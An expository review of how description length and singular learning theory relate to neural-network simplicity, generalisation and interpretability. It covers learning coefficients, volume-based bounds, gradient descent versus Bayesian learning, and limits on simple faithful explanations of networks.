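In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet argues that, if volume measures simplicity, it is only partly right to equate the simplest solution with the shortest program. The post considers a universal Turing machine that reads a program from a tape and has a small probability of misreading each symbol. These probabilities are the parameters, and the correct program is the point where they are all zero. The loss around that point measures how much the answer depends on each symbol.

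Suppose the machine reads a certain symbol once, and misreading it makes the answer wrong. If the probability of misreading is z, the probability of a wrong answer is also z. The loss grows as z², so the symbol contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient.

Suppose the program does the calculation three times, reading the symbol afresh each time, and takes a majority vote. A wrong answer requires at least two misreadings, which have a probability of about 3z², so the loss grows as z⁴ and the symbol contributes only 1/4. With a million observations, the unprotected symbol adds about 10 bits and the protected one about 5. Two programs of the same length can therefore predict the data equally well while the error-correcting one has a higher posterior probability.

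Murfet and Troiani (2025) give a formal version in *Programs as Singularities*. If a program gives the right answers despite any C misreadings from a chosen set of d possible ones, the learning coefficient for that set is at most d/(2(C + 1)). With 300 possible misreadings, the limit is 150 for C = 0 and 50 for C = 2. The set has to be restricted because a misreading in the last step can't be corrected and the voting mechanism can also fail, so the result doesn't improve the limit for a program in which every symbol can be misread.

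They also show that the geometry reflects some of a program's organisation. If a program handles two kinds of input by separate routes, the mixed second derivatives of the loss between symbols on different routes are zero. The learning coefficient therefore measures the computation as well as the behaviour. A network that adds by carrying and one that looks up each sum have the same K(f) but can have different learning coefficients. It is unknown whether training favours error correction in neural networks. Murfet suggests that "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another is removed, may be an example.

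*Simple versus Short* warned against assuming any link between Bayesian simplicity in neural networks and description length until somebody had worked out minimum description length for singular models. The 2025 theorem supplies such a link, since λ log n is the leading term in the length of an actual two-part code. But the code's lengths come from the network's parameter volumes, so the theorem does not equate λ with the length of a program. A protected symbol still adds less to the code length than an unprotected one. The theorem also does not identify which functions occupy large volumes in a given network design, or provide a practical way to build the grid and compute the volumes.

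### From parameter volume to Solomonoff induction

A post written at Goodfire AI, an interpretability company, uses volume to connect networks with programs. *From SLT to AIT* considers a Bayesian learner that starts with every weight setting in W equally likely, predicts a sequence of labels one at a time and updates after each. Choose any setting w as a reference. The learner's expected total code length for n labels is at most the sum of four terms:

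- the entropy of the labels, which no predictor can avoid
- the KL divergence between the true process and the reference network, added up over the labels
- log2(Vol(W)/V), where V is the volume of settings whose log-probabilities match the reference within ε on every possible input
- nε, for the tolerance

The learner's probability for the labels is an average over all of W. Dropping the contributions of settings that don't match the reference cannot raise this average, and each remaining setting gives the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the reference's probability. Taking −log2 of the resulting inequality gives the bound.

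We can choose the tolerance that makes the bound tightest. Suppose locating the reference to within 0.001 bits per label takes 1,000 bits. Over a million labels, the learner's total loss then exceeds the reference's by at most 2,000 bits. If locating it to within 0.0001 bits per label takes 1,332 bits, the excess is at most 1,432 bits.

This bound does not require independent data or infinitely many observations, so it still holds if a learner trained on pictures of animals outdoors starts receiving pictures taken indoors. However, a parameter setting counts toward the volume only if it matches the reference on every possible input, whereas singular learning theory requires a match only on average over the training distribution. The volume is therefore smaller and the description longer. The bound also limits only the total error of a learner that continues to receive labels. The learner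 could make many of the allowed errors on the first indoor pictures, so the bound is much less reassuring for a network whose weights are fixed after training.

The bound closely resembles one for programs. Suppose a learner gives equal probability to all programs of a fixed length, subject to limits on time and memory. Short programs get more of the total probability because they have more copies padded to the fixed length. The learner's loss relative to any efficient program is then at most about that program's length. Irrelevant weights in a network play the same role as padding in a program.

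The post offers two conjectures about how similar the two learners are. One is that a learner using programs can match any network, with an extra loss no greater than the length of a description of the network's design. According to the post, something like this is plausible because a computer can simulate a network to any required precision.

The other conjecture is that a learner using networks can match any program, with an extra loss of about the program's length plus the bits needed to specify a universal computer in the weights. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing programming languages. But this one is probably false for arbitrary designs, because polynomials with adjustable coefficients fit the post's broad definition of a network and can't simulate a computer. It might hold for recurrent networks or for transformers that feed their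 outputs back in as inputs, but a proof for transformers turned out to be harder than expected.

In the construction described in the discussion of *Proof idea*, some layers of a transformer simulate a universal computer and others store its program, so a shorter program leaves more weights free to vary. But with activations 768 numbers wide and 16-bit weights, the construction uses about 31,000 bits of weights for each bit of program. Its author calls this "stupidly inefficient" and hopes to improve it. Shaw and colleagues obtained a code for Transformers that is within a constant of program length, but they designed the prior for that purpose, whereas the conjecture concerns an ordinary uniform prior over the weights.

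Murfet objected that the two theories give complexity different roles. When the possible settings are continuous, a prior that favours short programs affects only the part of the description that doesn't grow with the data, whereas the learning coefficient multiplies log n. The post's author replied that program length enters through the volume and needs no special prior. They broadly agreed that program length, after allowing for the simulated computer and the inefficiency of storage, gives an upper limit on the learning coefficient, because unused program bits create degeneracy. The coefficient can be much lower than this limit, since the network may have a simpler way to make the same predictions.

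### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

All these results describe Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas training follows gradients from one random starting point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether singular learning theory also predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason to expect in advance that such methods prefer the most degenerate solutions.

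*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the standard argument that gradient descent on small random batches behaves like sampling from a Bayesian posterior, if the steps are small, each batch is a tiny part of the data, and the noise in the gradients changes slowly across the space of weights. Scherlis and Belrose note that in real networks the noise is stronger in steeper directions, so the match fails on small scales. They suggest a weaker claim, that the probability of training ending in a given low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's volume. The match also fails on some tasks. If a label depends on whether an unknown subset of 100 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, a Bayesian learner can usually identify the subset from a few more than 100 random examples, but gradients contain almost no information about it.

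Experiments with randomly chosen weights can test how much volume alone explains. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalised worse than trained ones. A later study with much more data found that typical low-loss settings often generalised as well as trained ones, or better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examined the range between these amounts of data. Its networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and were trained on 30, 300 or 600 small images.

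Drawing weights at random until they fit 600 images would take far too long. The experiments instead used a random walk that learns to visit rare combinations of training and test accuracy as often as common ones, to estimate how many weight settings give each combination. The advantage of gradient training over a random setting that fits the data generally shrank as the number of images grew. Volume may therefore explain more of generalisation when data are plentiful, although these networks were tiny and their training sets small.

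In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that in a simplified type of network, a product of matrices, random weights that fit the data generalise worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Gradient descent provably does better than random draws in some wide cases, so volume can't fully account for what training finds.

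We can avoid assuming that training is Bayesian by replacing the prior over weights with the distribution that training produces, as Yang and colleagues did for prequential codes. The resulting description length doesn't depend on the volume that the weights occupy, and it measures a network relative to both its design and its training procedure.

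## Is the shortest description of a network an explanation of it?

The shortest description of a trained network might be a poor explanation of it, because it could describe steps the network doesn't take, run for longer than anyone can wait, or make no sense to a reader. Some theorems seem to show that any description much simpler than a network must be wrong about it somewhere.

### The function and the steps

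The shortest program for addition modulo 113, one of the tasks in the grokking experiments, adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is above 112. A network can instead treat each number as an angle, with 113 equal steps to a full turn, and store the sines and cosines of those angles in its weights. Multiplying them in the right combinations gives the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles, and the network picks the answer whose angle is nearest. It needs no extra step to wrap round after 112, because a full turn ends where it began. Another network could store all 12,769 answers in a table of about 87,000 bits. All three methods compute the same function f, so K(f) is the same for each, but the shortest program describes only the first.

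A network's weights, the algorithm they carry out, and the function that results are distinct. A field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic blocks an engineer can connect into different circuits, has the same three levels. Every configuration file for a given chip has the same length, whether it sets up a single gate or a whole processor. Likewise, all networks of one design have the same uncompressed length, but some run much simpler algorithms than others.

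The algorithm matters even when two networks have identical outputs, and so do equally well on new inputs, because they can respond differently to a change. Removing one entry from the table spoils one sum, whereas removing one of the waves that encode the angles disturbs many. Further training can also separate networks that compute the same function. For example, the two-weight network with output abx returns x both at (1, 1) and at (2, 0.5). Suppose the target changes to 2x, so that the error is (ab − 2)², and training takes one gradient step of size 0.1. The weights (1, 1) become (1.2, 1.2), with output 1.44x, while (2, 0.5) becomes (2.1, 0.9), with output 1.89x. K(f) doesn't reflect these differences, because it is the length of the shortest program that computes f, whatever algorithm the network uses.

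The shortest description of a network's function is not enough to explain the network, because it can leave out the steps of the computation. This objection does not apply to the shortest description of the computation itself. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. "Add, then subtract 113 if necessary" fails this test for the network that does modular addition using angles, just as "always TRUE" leaves out the gates of the Alignment Research Center's circuit.

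It is harder to say which steps have to match. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a network can spread one step over several layers or fit several steps into one, so the boundaries between layers need not be the boundaries between steps. They compare interpretability methods by how closely each one has to follow the original network:

| What has to match | Example | What the explanation can miss |
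|---|---|---|
| Nothing inside the network | Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output | Any difference between two networks that compute the same function |
| The network's own parts, unchanged | Studies of single attention heads | Steps that cross several parts or share one |
| Each part, rewritten separately in simpler pieces | Transcoders | Regularities that involve several parts |
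| Only the output of the whole network | Graphs of influence between features in a substitute network | Which part of the original does the work |

A strict requirement can rule out the right algorithm, and a loose one can admit an algorithm that the network doesn't run. Extending a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that one can interpret a network only at some scale of precision and with some measure of precision. There is therefore no agreed definition yet of "the algorithm that the network runs".

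### Descriptions that take too long to run

A program can be a very short description of perfect chess and still take too long for any player to use it to choose a move. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by marking every legal position as a win, a draw or a loss. The program might take only 5,000 bits, but there are more than 10^44 legal positions. At a billion billion positions per second, it would run for over three billion billion years.

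In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure of the computation needed to produce an object from a short description. In its simplest version, the depth of an object is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest. The definition allows these s extra bits because a slightly longer program is sometimes far faster. If every fast program for an object is at least 50 bits longer than the shortest program, coin tosses are at least 2^50 times less likely to produce any given fast program than the shortest one, which is a reason to think that the object has a long history.

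A million ones and a million coin tosses are both shallow, since a program close to the shortest possible can print either one quickly. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, because the short program that produces them has to carry out a very long training run, and nobody knows a fast program of nearly the same length. Depth measures how much computation it takes to produce an object from its short description, but it doesn't describe what that computation achieves.

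Another approach, proposed by Levin, is to add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the time adds one bit. But 10^44 steps add only about 146 bits to the chess program, which would still score better than any usable account of chess that took more than 5,146 bits.

Finzi and colleagues' measure, epiplexity, limits computation time instead of adding a penalty for it. Like sophistication, it counts only the model part of the description. Suppose a sender wants to record which of a million chess positions are wins for White, and the receiver already has the positions. Half are wins, so listing the results directly takes a million bits. The figures below are invented, except for the noise parts, which are calculated from model accuracies of 80%, 95% and 100%.

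| Time allowed | Best model | Model part (bits) | Noise part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Count the pieces | 500 | 722,000 | 722,500 |
| Moderate | A learned rule for judging positions | 200,000 | 286,000 | 486,000 |
| Unlimited | Work through every position | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The epiplexity of the same chess data depends on how much time the observer has. It is 500 bits for an observer with little time, who can't use most of the structure. It rises to 200,000 bits for an observer with a moderate amount of time, who has to learn a great deal about chess, and falls to 5,000 bits for one with unlimited time, who needs only the rules.

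A time limit also helps to identify a network's algorithm. The four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied performs on the order of a hundred million arithmetic operations per token, so a procedure that needs far more can't be the one it runs. But a person doing one operation per second would need about three years to work through one token, so an explanation for people needs a much tighter limit. Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a topic for future work because standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which human readers don't have.

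### Descriptions that nobody can read

A short, fast description that matches the network's steps can still be unreadable, so Gauderis and colleagues add two lengths. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to state how the network's parts fit together and what each part computes. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to translate those parts into terms the reader understands.

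The example for the first length is a small network that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each part or connection takes 16.

| Description | Parts and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table of weights | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animals and colours share a hidden step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Only the animals use the hidden step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
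| No hidden step, separate tables | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

The first three rows are theirs. The fourth goes further by multiplying together the two tables of weights that lead to the animal scores, which leaves every output unchanged. This description is the shortest, but it omits four numbers that the network computes on the way to the animal scores. If those numbers stood for fur, wings, claws and size, the reader would lose the most informative part of the account.

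Under their parsimony criterion, a shorter decomposition is a better explanation if and only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Removing the hidden step saves 608 bits of representation, so it is worthwhile only if the new parts take at most 608 more bits to explain.

Nobody knows how to measure those extra bits, because they depend on what the reader already understands. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the code for representations so that a shorter description never has parts that are harder to interpret. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior that favours readable parts, for example sparse or low-dimensional ones. Any shortening then satisfies the parsimony criterion, but only because of how they define the code. The difficulty is now to find such a prior, and the simple code in their own example doesn't have the required property. Requiring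 independent additivity for sparse autoencoders is a cruder way to build readability into the score.

The sum of the two lengths is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. A researcher can lower that limit without making the shortest explanation any shorter.

### Can people understand what networks learn?

A prior that favours readable parts is useful only if networks have such parts, an assumption Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle fails if a network relies heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which humans could not understand however they were explained.

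They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class undefined. They model the principle on computational universality, the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other, and hope for a similar theory in which one intelligence can understand another of the same class.

The analogy is incomplete because a person with enough paper and time could simulate any network by hand without understanding it. Being able to simulate every network therefore doesn't imply being able to understand every network. The strong principle also assumes that people have sufficient time, memory aids and good explanations, so it could be true even if no one ever understood a particular network in practice.

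Gauderis and colleagues stress that their formal results do not depend on explanatory optimism. They argue that if the prior favours readable parts and no shorter decomposition exists, the network's parts have no simpler interpretation. But nobody can search every decomposition, so failing to find a shorter one is only weak evidence that the network is incomprehensible.

### Simplicity is one virtue among several

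In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity is one of the most important. They consider measuring it by description length, by Kolmogorov complexity and, more crudely, by the number of entities an explanation assumes.

Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when it was devised. Suppose we have seen a network add only three pairs of numbers modulo 113. A table of the three answers takes about 20 bits. If a program for the general rule takes 300 bits, the table is the shorter description until we have seen 44 sums. But only the rule gives the right answer to a fourth sum.

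Ayonrinde and Jaburi also take up the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever happens. In their formal version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases its log-likelihood minus its complexity. An explanation with an unnecessary exception fails this test, because deleting the exception makes it simpler without losing accuracy. The test is less effective against tables. Deleting an entry from the table of sums saves about 7 bits and leaves about 7 more bits of data unexplained, so the score hardly changes.

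A good explanation should also make predictions that could turn out false, contain no contradictions, and follow the chain of causes inside the network. It is better if it connects observations that seemed unrelated and appeals to general laws about networks. Description length captures some of these virtues, since connecting observations usually saves bits, but it doesn't favor a causal account over a correlation that predicts the same data equally well.

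### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the network's function f. The central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g).

The theorem guarantees only one difference, which may be on an input that nobody will ever use. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^602 possible texts of 128 tokens. The theorem also concerns K(f), which can be far smaller than the length of the weights. For example, a network with a billion weights that adds modulo 113 has an exact explanation of its behaviour in a few hundred bits. Even when K(f) is large, Chaitin's limit prevents anyone from proving that it exceeds a few thousand bits.

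Rao's further results vary in strength:

- **Smallest possible error.** If the explanation is too simple, its worst error is at least the smallest distance between a correct output and any other output. When outputs are real numbers, another output can be as close as we like, so this minimum is zero.
- **Random functions.** Rao states that almost every random yes-or-no function of n binary digits defeats any explanation more than slightly shorter than the full table of 2^n answers, in that the explanation errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false. An explanation can list 60% of the answers and give the more common answer for the rest, which makes it wrong on at most 20% of inputs. The proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.
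- **Smooth functions.** One can explain any function that changes at a limited rate by dividing the input space into small cubes and stating one value for each. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But this is an upper limit on the bits needed, and some smooth functions need far fewer. The average of a thousand numbers has an exact program of one line.
- **Explanations near one input.** Rao argues that these need very few bits. That is true if the neighbourhood is so small that the output barely changes, because a single number then describes it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof leaves out the bits needed to store a different value for each small region.

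Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The proof requires the smallest possible error to grow with the network's complexity, but the formula for that error doesn't depend on complexity. Rao also advises that a rule requiring explanations should specify how simple and how accurate they must be, and for which inputs. This advice doesn't depend on the proof.

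Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality and conclude from it that four things can't occur together: a complex environment, an AI that performs well in it, a completely faithful explanation of the AI, and an explanation that people can understand. They treat an explanation as understandable only if it is short. A person reading English without a break gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take four years to read.

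By a completely faithful explanation, they mean a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every output to any precision. For an input x and an output y,

code length of y under the AI + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x),

up to a constant and a logarithmic term. C(y|x) is a version of the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(y|x). The explanation supplies the AI's probabilities, and an ideal code for those probabilities supplies y, so the two together form a program that prints y when given x. If the right answers are complex and the AI gives them high probabilities, the explanation has to be long.

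The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output y, because C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of y. For an answer of 1,000 characters, or 7,000 bits, the required length is at most about 1,000 characters, which anyone who can read the answer can also read.

The inequality is stricter if we treat many questions as one input. Suppose an AI reliably answers a million unrelated factual questions, and each answer contains 20 bits that nobody could work out from the question. A complete explanation must then contain at least about 20 million bits, which would take 43 hours to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. Most of it would be a list of facts, which would be long but not hard to understand.

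Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result covers only complete faithfulness and ignores running time. An explanation can be much shorter if we allow a small error. For example, Gross and colleagues trained transformers to find the largest of four numbers. The explanation "It returns the largest number" takes perhaps a few hundred bits and is wrong about the average network on only about 13,400 inputs. Making it exact would require a list of those exceptions, which could take up to 240,000 bits. We need that list to know when the network fails, but not to know what it usually does.
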